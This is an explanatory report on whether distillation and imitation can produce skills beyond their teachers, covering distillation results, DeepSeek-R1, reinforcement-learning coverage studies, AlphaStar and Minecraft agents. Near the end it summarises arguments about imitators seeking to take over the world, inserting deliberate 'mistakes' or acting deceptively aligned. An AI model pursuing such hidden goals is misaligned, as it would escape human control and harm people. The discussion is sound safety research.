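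Students of specialised teachers may still solve some tasks their teachers can't. Wang, Zhang and colleagues collected 121 training tasks that their teacher model had failed ten times in a row. On a retest, the teacher solved 8 of them, the student trained with ordinary on-policy distillation solved 16, and the best student trained with a curriculum solved 25. Selecting tasks the teacher had failed favours the students here too, but the results still make it unlikely that the teacher's ability is a strict limit on the student's in every task.

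A general teacher is not always easy to beat either. None of Wang, Zhang and colleagues' students outperformed a general 30-billion-parameter teacher, although the best came close. In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a general 72-billion-parameter teacher corrected only the earliest mistake in each attempt. After imitating the corrected attempts, the seven-billion-parameter student averaged 46.1 on mathematics and search questions, below the teacher's 51.1. The student reached 52.3 after reinforcement learning.

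### Merging specialists at scale

Several large developers use on-policy distillation to merge specialised teachers into one model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using imitation and then reinforcement learning to train separate experts in fields such as mathematics, coding and agentic tasks, and then distilling them into a single student. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) puts the number of teachers at more than ten.

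*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Across seven tests, the merged model scored between 2.2 points below and 1.8 points above the specialist for each field. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, it scored 73.4% and its specialist 74.2%. Because the merged model nearly matches every specialist, it is probably better overall than any one of them, but the specialists' added skill came from reinforcement learning.

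The merging itself closely resembles reinforcement learning. One version of Ma and colleagues' method runs on ordinary reinforcement learning software and changes only the score for each token $y_t$ that the student writes:

$$\hat A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

The score is positive when the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does. For agentic tasks, the developer also needs environments for the student to act in. An inspector looking for environments and large-scale sampling would therefore find both, even though the student was only imitating the teacher.

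Merging teachers' skills into one student doesn't guarantee that the student can use them together. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, taught students pairs of skills, such as coding and reading long documents. The students improved on the separate skills on average, but scored 18% to 24% lower than the best teacher on tasks that required both.

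### Where the students' strengths came from

If a student overtakes its teacher by combining the teacher's strengths with its own, the student's earlier training matters as much as the distillation. Zhong and colleagues started from finished Gemma and Qwen models and give no training history for them. A small commercial model may already have learned from a much larger one. Wang, Zhou and colleagues cite the previous Qwen generation as an example of such distillation.

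If the student's good choices came from a stronger model that had taught it earlier, then the teacher it overtook was not the best teacher in its training data, and the teacher limit would still hold. If the choices came from earlier reinforcement learning, the origin claim would hold as well. The result would count against either claim only if the choices came from human text or arose during the distillation. An unknown training history can also distort test scores. Lyu and colleagues avoided using a newer Qwen model on their older tests because the model's training data might have included the answers.

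One of Zhong and colleagues' measurements complicates their explanation. Before training, the Gemma student gave a median probability of 0.2% to the commands that their modified method later protected. By the time the method protected them, the median was 88%. Most were therefore not strengths the student already had, unlike the 99% decision in the two-decision model. Perhaps the student knew roughly what to do but not how to phrase commands in the game, or perhaps corrections on some tasks generalised to others, which would be closer to new skill. But the method protects only commands the student has used in a successful attempt, so the sample leaves out whatever the student failed to learn.

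We can also learn little about the frontier limit from these results, because the students beat the models correcting them, not the best agents available. Yu, Lu and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter student scored 95.3% on ALFWorld with reinforcement learning, more than any of the students Zhong and colleagues trained.

### What a clean experiment would need

Wang, Zhou and colleagues come closest to removing the problem of a model's training history. They trained a 100-million-parameter model from scratch on mathematics problems that take 2 to 10 operations. They then trained one copy by reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, and used it to teach another copy by on-policy distillation. The student gained 93–96% as much as the teacher on problems of that length, and 76–86% as much on longer problems that neither had practised.

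This student fell short of its teacher, but it had little chance to do better in this experiment. Teacher and student began as the same model, so they started with the same strengths. The problems also involved no actions in an environment.

A better test would use an agentic task and a student whose background is different but fully documented, with no reinforcement learning or text written by other models. Researchers would first train the teacher with reinforcement learning until it stopped improving, and test it at its best settings. They would then train the student without using any information about success, even to choose starting points, and decide when to stop training before seeing any test results. They would also need a control student trained without a teacher, because Ding and Zhang matched ordinary on-policy distillation just by penalising unlikely tokens.

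The most informative experiment would compare two students that differ in one known skill, for instance because only one was trained on human records of heating food. If only that student overtakes the teacher on heating tasks, overshoot comes from combining existing skills. If both do, distillation has produced something that neither the teacher nor the student's earlier data supplied. To test the frontier limit as well, the teacher would have to be the best agent available for the task.

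## DeepSeek-R1 and the models distilled from it

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length in writing before it answers, and six smaller models trained to imitate that reasoning. The company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), later appeared in the journal *Nature*. It is the strongest case for the view that reinforcement learning creates skill and imitation only passes it on, because it explains how DeepSeek trained R1, gives scores for R1 and the smaller models, and describes an attempt to train a small model directly by reinforcement learning.

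The DeepSeek-R1 case concerns mathematics, coding and science questions that a model answers in a single response, so any conclusion about agentic skill is an extrapolation. DeepSeek-R1 couldn't use tools such as search engines, and DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long.

### How the large model learned

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had only learned to predict text. The model generated 16 answers to each question, and training compared each answer's reward with the group's average, as in the program-repair example in the first section. A program checked final answers against known solutions or ran code against tests. The reward also depended on whether the answer followed a set format, but not on how the model reasoned. The researchers skipped the usual first round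 of imitation because they suspected that human examples would keep the model from finding better ways to reason.

AIME is a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches.

This model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote answers that were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To fix that, the researchers took thousands of its correct answers, had people and another model rewrite them in a more natural style, and used them for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model scored only 59.0% on AIME, and reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0%. Another round of fine-tuning and a last round of reinforcement learning produced DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8%.

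### Copying 800,000 samples

DeepSeek also used the data from that second round of fine-tuning to train the small models. It fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with no reinforcement learning. To make the data, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each question from the version that scored 74.0% and kept only the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning samples. It then added about 200,000 samples of other work, such as writing and translation.

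For comparison, the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science questions, without any samples from the large model. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on a single attempt. MATH-500 has easier competition problems than AIME, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming-contest problems.

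| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Version that wrote the reasoning samples | 74.0 | 95.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen, 7 billion, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
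| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

Every student scored below DeepSeek-R1 on all four tests, as the teacher limit predicts, though none had more than about a tenth of its parameters. Their actual teacher was mostly the earlier version, and the 32-billion-parameter student nearly matched that version on AIME. Their ratings on Codeforces, a programming contest site, were nearly the same (1691 for the student and 1687 for the teacher).

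After DeepSeek fine-tuned the large model itself on the collection, the model scored 78.1% on AIME, four points higher than the version that generated the reasoning samples. Outcome filtering can produce such a gain. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the fine-tuned model did slightly worse than its teacher on MATH-500, so the gain may be due to chance.

### Cheaper than reinforcement learning

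The distilled 32-billion-parameter model beat the one trained by reinforcement learning on every test, by almost 26 points on AIME. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which had 20 times as many parameters and had already been through reinforcement learning. It therefore shows that copying a strong model's solutions takes less compute than having a weak model find them, but it provides little evidence about which method is better when no strong model exists. In early trials on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve AIME scores.

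DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence "may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning". The second conclusion is a cautious version of the frontier limit that gives the base model as much weight as reinforcement learning. It is a forecast, since the experiments with small student models could hardly have produced a model better than DeepSeek-R1.

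### More than style

Two years earlier, many researchers doubted that imitation could pass on this much. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models trained on ChatGPT's output. These models picked up ChatGPT's style and followed instructions better, which impressed human raters, but they hardly improved at factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. The paper concluded that developers of open models needed better base models.

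The distilled Qwen models contradict the finding about problem solving. Even the smallest got three times GPT-4o's score on AIME. Since that finding, the base models had become much better, the training samples contained long worked reasoning, and a check had removed wrong answers. DeepSeek's results don't separate the effects of these changes.

The finding about facts has held up better. The smallest student scored 16 points below GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of scientific knowledge as well as reasoning. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter students only roughly equalled GPT-4o there, although they scored more than 50% on AIME. Learning to reason from a teacher's samples apparently doesn't give a small model the teacher's knowledge.

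### Whether the base model already had the skill

Reinforcement learning raised the AIME score by 62 points before any models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which seems to support the origin claim. But DeepSeek-V3-Base had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and on some web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this training let the model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then identify and strengthen the good ones. If so, much of the skill existed before reinforcement learning began.

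DeepSeek tried to rule out copying from other reasoning models by training Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-trained version. Reinforcement learning can therefore bring out long reasoning in a model that never saw a reasoning model's output. The experiment can't show whether the skill was already present in text written by people.

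Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for that latent skill by comparing coverage before and after reinforcement learning. They sampled up to 1,024 answers to each problem. If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes at least one correct answer is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

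A model can improve on single attempts while its coverage, the share of problems it can solve given many attempts, shrinks. Suppose the base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

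Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and questions about images. The table shows results for a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems it was not trained on.

| Steps of reinforcement learning | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, the same base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among the 23.

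A model with hundreds of attempts might guess a numerical answer, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. The pattern also held in coding, where guessing is almost impossible because a program has to pass every test. In a smaller check on two AIME problems, the base model gave the trained model's answers about as high a probability as its own most typical ones.

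By contrast, the seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model, no matter how many attempts the two were given. In these experiments, imitation expanded what a model could do while reinforcement learning did not, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that imitation only copies.

Yue and colleagues did not compare DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3-Base, so they did not test where the student's new solutions came from. If reinforcement learning only made DeepSeek-V3-Base's existing solutions more frequent, the student's new skill came originally from text on the web, and the origin claim is false in this case. If reinforcement learning added solutions, the claim may be true. The models Yue and colleagues tested had at most 32 billion parameters, so their results are only indirect evidence about a model 20 times larger.

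Their findings also matter for a rule against reinforcement learning. After 450 steps of reinforcement learning, the seven-billion-parameter model solved 42.5% of its training problems on single attempts. Before that training, it had already solved 67.2% of them at least once in 256 attempts. A student model that perfectly imitated those successes would beat the model trained by reinforcement learning, at least on the same problems. If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at problems it can already solve, repeated sampling with a checker could in principle replace it.

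### Longer training and harder problems

The best-known reply is *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which argues that Yue and colleagues' models had not trained for long enough. ProRL trains for many more steps on a wide variety of tasks, and regularly resets the reference model, which otherwise holds training back. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, coverage kept growing on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar kinds of problem, and levelled off on others. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that both sides are right about different stages of training. Early on, a model mostly repeats solutions that already work, which narrows its coverage, and later it starts to produce rare good solutions more often.

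*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan et al., 2025), a less optimistic study that shares four authors with *ProRL*, counted the questions that various models solved only before or only after reinforcement learning. Across the tests, more questions were solved only before it than only after it.

Standard reinforcement learning teaches a model nothing about problems it never solves, yet *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that new skill would show on exactly these problems. One solution is to make them temporarily easier. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) took 128 problems that a model could not solve and trained it with a teacher's guidance, starting near the end of each solution and working backwards. The model then solved a larger share of AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 256. On average, it did as well as a model trained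 by the standard method on 2,000 problems. Reinforcement learning did not produce the new skill alone, however, because the teacher supplied information that the model's own attempts could not.

New skills can also come from combining old ones. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model first learned functions such as $f$ and $g$ separately. Reinforcement learning then taught it to compute $f(g(x))$, which the earlier training had left out. *Select and Improve* could not reproduce this result without some combined examples in the fine-tuning data.

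### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only sharpens those it already has. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (November 2026) calls the question open and suggests that the answer depends on how well the base model can already do the task. Training mainly sharpens existing abilities if the model often succeeds, while long training can extend them if it struggles. However, long training on hard problems can also make the model lose the ability to solve easier ones.

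Most of the recent evidence on short training favours sharpening. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training improved reasoning modestly, though much of the overall gain came from better formatting. Verma's base model could not solve ten competition problems in 64 attempts. They remained unsolved after training, so he cancelled a longer run. He had only 30 problems and did not try the *ProRL* recipe, so his result is weak evidence against it.

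*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much has to change for a base model to perform like a trained one. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning had raised a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers let the base model write each answer but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4%, an increase about 90% as large as the one from reinforcement learning. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, raised its accuracy to 13.2%.

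Since one word can partly bring out the skill, the base model must already have had some of it. The remaining substitutions are harder to interpret. When the researchers kept the same opening but used the base model's most probable token at the other points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%. Reinforcement learning had therefore taught the model some choices that it would not make just by picking its most probable token more often. The mixture also solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so improving accuracy does not have to reduce coverage.

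Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding seems mostly to make models more reliable at producing solutions they could already find. Claims that it gives them new abilities are most credible when training is long, the base model is weak at the task, or the problems are arranged so that the model can start making progress.

### The same test for agents

Yue and colleagues suggested that training with many rounds of action and feedback might produce the new skill they had not found. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this on a seven-billion-parameter model that could search a small collection of paragraphs. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning and another by imitation, both on the same 200 questions. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

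| Type of problem | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do when each step depends on the one before, but their numbers are too small to establish this. In the last row, reinforcement learning gained five problems and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time if the two models were equally good. The imitation model also gained five mathematics problems, although its training included no mathematics, which suggests how much such counts can vary by chance.

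The difference between reinforcement learning and imitation in the last row is more convincing. Nine problems were solvable only with reinforcement learning and one only with imitation, and a split this uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. But the demonstrations were constructed artificially from the dataset's notes on which paragraphs contained the answer, so the student never saw a capable agent decide what to search for.

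*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence from four interactive tests, including coding, database queries and a grid game called FrozenLake. The trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, unlike the models in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Golubev and colleagues' software agents, described in the first section, also gained coverage, though this was measured over only ten attempts.

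The trained agents were better at recovering from mistakes but did not generally choose better actions. Zhu and colleagues put a trained model and its base model in identical situations and scored each one's next action. The trained model did better in only 46.8% of situations in the coding test and 42.8% in FrozenLake. When the researchers inserted a wrong action, the trained model made the better next move about two thirds of the time and went on to finish 51.3% of the FrozenLake games, compared with 38.6% for the base model. Its lead shrank or disappeared when they allowed only a few turns, which left little time to recover.

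Zhu and colleagues also found that the base model assigned fairly high probabilities to most of the trained model's individual actions, but the trained model gave its complete successful trajectories a far higher probability than the base model did. Part of that difference may reflect wording, because the calculation includes the reasoning the models wrote. Still, the finding suggests why the results for agents differ from those for mathematics. If a task takes 40 correct choices and the base model makes each one half the time, it will complete the task about once in a trillion attempts. If training raises each choice to 95%, the success rate rises to 13%, as in the chess example. Training has then created a practical ability to finish the task, even though none of the individual choices is new.

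For long tasks, then, the origin claim requires only that reinforcement learning make known actions reliable enough to complete the task, not that it invent new ones. Sampling the base model and imitating its successes can't replace reinforcement learning here, because there would be no successes to imitate. A developer avoiding reinforcement learning would have to start with shorter tasks, give the model hints, or copy someone who can already do the whole task.

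## Agents that learned from people

A model that became a capable agent just by copying people would refute the origin claim, at least in the form that matters to a regulator, because no laboratory taught people their skills. Video games are a good place to look for such a model because players have left huge numbers of recordings, and researchers can test an agent before and after adding reinforcement learning.

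### StarCraft from replays

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and command hundreds of units in real time. A game lasts around ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, and each player sees only part of what the other is doing. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar became the first program to reach Grandmaster, the game's top league. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes how DeepMind trained it by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. DeepMind entered the agent in the game's official online matches after each stage, so the results show how much each stage contributed.

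For the imitation stage, the researchers trained a network to predict each action in 971,000 replays from players rated above 3,500, roughly the top 22%. They then fine-tuned it on 16,000 winning replays from players rated above 6,200, which is a form of outcome filtering. Fine-tuning raised the network's win rate against the game's built-in Elite opponent from 87% to 96% in one type of match. Online, the agent averaged a rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players.

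AlphaStar had already learned, entirely from people, to run an economy, build an army and fight well enough to beat most StarCraft II players. This is enough to refute the strict version of the origin claim.

The StarCraft agent did not surpass its teachers. They were all rated above 3,500, so it was close to the weakest of them and far below the experts whose wins it had trained on last. ChessFormer 1000, by contrast, ended up nearly 500 points above the players it copied. Small errors have many more chances to add up in StarCraft, which may explain the difference. The researchers also wanted this stage to produce a wide variety of strategies for later training, and they might have got a stronger player from the same replays if they had only wanted to win.

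Copies of the imitator then spent 44 days playing one another in a league, which included agents trained specifically to exploit the others' weaknesses. The final agents reached ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 with the game's three factions, above 99.8% of ranked players. Vinyals and colleagues approximate the chance that a player rated $r$ beats one rated $r_i$ as

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r-r_i}{568}\right)$$

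where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Going by the average ratings, the imitator would win about one game in 60,000 against the final agent. The formula is probably unreliable at such a distance, but reinforcement learning clearly put AlphaStar in a different class.

Human data still mattered in this second stage. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse at first if it tries air units, and it is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of steps needed to use them well. The researchers therefore penalised the agents for straying from the imitator's choices, and sometimes rewarded them for following build orders from human games. They found this use of human data "critical". Reinforcement learning doesn't always need human data, since programs have mastered chess and Go through self-play alone.

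### Minecraft from videos

StarCraft replays record every action, but most recordings of people doing tasks don't. For example, people have posted vast amounts of footage online of Minecraft, an open-ended game of gathering materials and making tools, but the footage doesn't show which keys the players pressed.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI solved this problem with a second model in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. They paid contractors to play while software logged their key presses and mouse movements. They used about 2,000 hours of this play to train a model that works out what a player did from the frames before and after. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the result of the action is already visible. The model got 90.6% of key presses right, and they used it to label 70,000 hours of online video. They then trained an agent to imitate the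 labelled play. The agent used a mouse and keyboard, as a person would, at 20 actions per second.

| Training | What the agent achieved |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | Almost no reward; never reliably collected logs |
| Imitation of online videos | Planks and a few crafting tables, but no tools |
| The same, then imitation of contractors building houses | Wooden and stone tools |
| Imitation of online videos, then reinforcement learning | Iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
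| Imitation of online videos, then of early-game videos, then reinforcement learning | Iron pickaxes, diamonds and occasionally a diamond pickaxe |

Imitating online videos taught the agent to cut down trees, swim, hunt animals and raid villages for supplies. It was still a poor player, making 0.19 crafting tables an hour against 5.44 for the contractors, who needed about 970 actions for each. Further imitation of contractors building houses multiplied the agent's rate by 213, to about 40 an hour. That is far more tables than a player needs, so the stone tools it made, which take a practised player about 2,790 actions, are better evidence of progress.

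During reinforcement learning, the agent had to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new world, and it was rewarded for each item needed along the way. Practised players usually need more than 20 minutes. The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, found diamonds in almost 20% and made the diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People given the same goal did worse on the first two, at 57% and 15%, but better on the diamond pickaxe, at 12%.

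Reinforcement learning alone failed because it had no successes to reinforce. Collecting one log requires holding down the attack button for 60 steps in a row. An agent that had a 50% chance of pressing it at each step would succeed about once in a billion billion attempts.

Baker and colleagues suspected that imitation had also left the agent with skills it hadn't yet shown, such as some ability to smelt iron, which it had watched people do but had never done from start to finish itself. They penalised the agent for departing from the imitator's behaviour, to keep it from losing such skills before they became useful. Without the penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 games. The full run took about 1.3 million games, or some 25 years of play.

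Whether imitation or reinforcement learning created the ability to find diamonds depends partly on how "created" is defined, as with the language models in the previous section. Imitation supplied actions that random exploration would almost never have found, and reinforcement learning joined them into a sequence that an agent trained only by imitation could not complete. Under the origin claim, only reinforcement learning's contribution counts as creating the ability.

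### Later agents and early tool use

Labelling videos has since spread beyond Minecraft. *D2E* (2025) describes a labelling model that was trained on several kinds of games and can infer players' actions in games it wasn't trained on. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, found a simpler source of labels. Some players' videos show an on-screen controller that lights up as they press its buttons, so a model can read the actions from the video. The researchers collected 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games this way.

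They trained one agent on all of this data by imitation alone. Without further training, it completed a fair share of 30 tasks in ten commercial games, including fights, platform jumping and exploration. It did about as well in worlds newly generated for each attempt as in fixed ones it might have memorised. The researchers also left one game out of the training data, then fine-tuned the agent on a small amount of play from that game. The fine-tuned agent completed up to 52% more tasks than an agent trained on that game alone, though the average gain in a related comparison was about 10%.

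This is evidence that skills copied from people carry over to new games, but the skills are fairly short-range. The agent chooses its actions from a single frame, most tasks last a few minutes at most, and Magne and colleagues chose tasks where the first image makes clear what to do. They note that reinforcement learning has produced superhuman players of individual games, but that these players are expensive to produce and narrow.

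A third project combined imitation and reinforcement learning without letting the agent play the game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a model on recordings to predict what Minecraft would show after each action. Their agent, Dreamer 4, first imitated the recorded play and then practised by reinforcement learning inside the model's predictions. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds, a task of more than 20,000 actions, by learning from recordings alone, and it used a hundredth of the data behind OpenAI's agent. Dreamer 4 shows that reinforcement learning can take place with no game or other real environment running. It doesn't show that imitation is enough, because the researchers added the practice stage to get beyond the behaviour in the recordings.

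Language models got a similar head start from text. By 2022, before reinforcement learning on agentic tasks was common, developers could give a general model one or two worked examples and have it issue searches or commands and respond to the results. Magne and colleagues mention early systems that connected language models to games through handwritten interfaces. These systems could solve complex tasks, but each needed a lot of design and tuning for its game. Such agents were often unreliable, but like the prompted teacher that Kang and colleagues used, they are evidence that a model can act without practising first.

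### Whether copying people stops at human level

The game-playing imitators all remained below the best people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* still argues that a developer can't rely on imitation to keep AI at human level, for several reasons. A language model learns from nearly everyone who has written anything, so it can plan with a breadth of knowledge no individual has. It can use tools and write new ones, and computers can search through possibilities much faster than people. Many copies can also work together and exchange information far faster than human colleagues.

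Only the first of these reasons is about what a model learns. The others would apply even to a perfect copy of one ordinary person, because a million such copies working at high speed could do things that no person can. This matters to regulators, who care about what a system can do, whether or not the ability is in its weights. It also means that testing a single model with no tools and little time could miss most of the danger. The paper's example of fast search is AlphaGo, which mastered Go by first imitating human games and then using reinforcement learning, so it is not a pure case of imitation.

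*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) adds two more ways a model trained on human data could outperform people. It might approach the data with different assumptions and find patterns that people missed, such as cycles in old astronomical records. It might also learn the unspoken knowledge behind people's judgements, which researchers could then use in ways those people can't. The essay found little evidence of superhuman performance at the time. One difficulty is that a test that treats human answers as correct can't detect better ones.

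The case that imitators exceed individual experts is easiest to make for breadth. A model trained on public code has learned more programming languages than any programmer, even if a specialist knows one or two of them better. When it continues a particular person's writing, it also imitates that person's ignorance, but what it learned from everyone else is still in its weights. Proponents say it would be surprising if no prompt or further training could ever bring out that knowledge.

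A related argument is that predicting text can be harder than writing it. A scientist reporting an experiment only has to copy down the result, but a model would have to know the result to predict it. The training objective therefore keeps rewarding improvement past human level. This shows only that there is room for more skill, since a model may never learn to make the harder predictions.

Sceptics answer that the knowledge may be scattered, so that a model can recall certain facts only when the text sounds like someone who knows them. Many prompts together would then bring out all the knowledge, but no single prompt would get the model to combine it.

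The forum post *What kinds of algorithms do multi human imitators learn* describes several ways a model that imitates many people might work, and what further training would do in each case. If the model is like a collection of separate copies of people, fine-tuning can only turn it into a slightly different person. If it has one broad understanding of the world and works out what each writer would know, reinforcement learning might just set it to imitate someone who knows everything and plans well, so a small amount of training could greatly increase its ability. The writers call this speculation and say they spent less than an hour on it.

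The experiments with invented facts give some support to both sides. Students combined facts from different experts, but did so much more reliably when they wrote down the intermediate step. Knowing a lot is also different from being able to finish a long task. AlphaStar's imitator learned from hundreds of thousands of games and was still no match for a good professional.

### The argument that imitators would be safe

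Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of humans would very probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept everyone's death if they did. A system that seized control and let humanity die out would therefore be imitating people very badly, and training it to imitate well discourages such behaviour.

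Most of the objections they consider involve some part of the imitator pursuing its own goals. In one of them, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that to predict a person well, a model may need an internal process that decides what to think about and has accurate prediction as its goal. Since more resources would help with almost any goal, this process might try to take over the world to get them.

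Cohen and Hutter reply that the process would have no reason to think it could affect the world. It needs some model of what its choices do. In the simplest model that fits its experience, its choices affect a calculation, and nothing after the calculation matters. The process may know a great deal about the Earth, including the computer it runs on. But to plan a takeover, it would also have to represent how choices it has never made would change that computer and then everything else. This would make its model more complex without improving its predictions, so training should favour the simpler model.

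Another objection, from the researcher Paul Christiano, is that a very powerful predictor might assign some probability to its data being produced by intelligent beings elsewhere. These beings would match human behaviour for a long time and then insert a few well-timed "mistakes" that served their own interests. If the predictor gave this explanation enough weight, it would output the mistakes.

Cohen and Hutter answer that a simpler explanation is always available. The predictor can leave out the beings and suppose that its data come directly from whatever range of worlds they choose from. Christiano suggests that specifying where in a world the data come from is complicated, which might make an explanation involving the beings simpler after all. But the beings would have to pick out the same place, so including them doesn't simplify the explanation.

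They also respond to four other arguments, including one about deceptive alignment, the worry that a system might behave well in training and then pursue a different goal later.

Their conclusion conflicts less with *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* than it seems to, and Cohen contributed to both papers. An imitator could know more than any person and still have no wish to harm people. The disagreement is sharper over what happens when a developer runs a great many imitators. The main argument relies on what people have done, but no person has ever been able to make a million copies of themselves. Each copy might imitate faithfully while the group did something unprecedented. The argument also covers only systems trained to imitate, not models that a developer later improves by reinforcement learning.

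### Copying an expert who is still learning

AlphaStar's imitator would have stayed at about the same rating however many more games it played, because its weights were no longer changing. The people it had copied could keep improving. In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that imitation in general has this limit. In his view, a model can learn by imitation to do what an expert does, but not to keep learning as the expert does.

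Byrnes gives the example of a program that learns the Atari game Breakout from scratch by reinforcement learning. A second model watches the program's whole history and learns to predict its moves. The developer then freezes the second model's weights and lets it play. Byrnes expects it to play well, but not to keep improving over the next ten million moves or to discover strategies that the first program never showed it.

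The first program improves by changing its weights, and each change builds on the ones before. The student's weights are fixed, so it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of such changes in its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing its input. An ideal learner that could consider every possible program would eventually find the right learning algorithm, but a transformer can only learn what a transformer can compute. The developer could let the student update its weights by running the first program's learning algorithm, but then the improvement would no longer come from imitation.

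Byrnes accepts that a model might reproduce what people can learn in a minute, but his argument concerns much longer periods. A group of brilliant people sealed off from the world for a hundred years would develop new sciences. He doubts that a group of language models with fixed weights would do the same, however much text each could hold in its context window.

If Byrnes is right, there is a good reason for the frontier limit. Imitation could still combine existing skills in one system and make them more reliable, but new fields of skill would have to come from systems that learn from their own experience. Byrnes expects someone to invent such a system eventually.

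### The linear-algebra thought experiment

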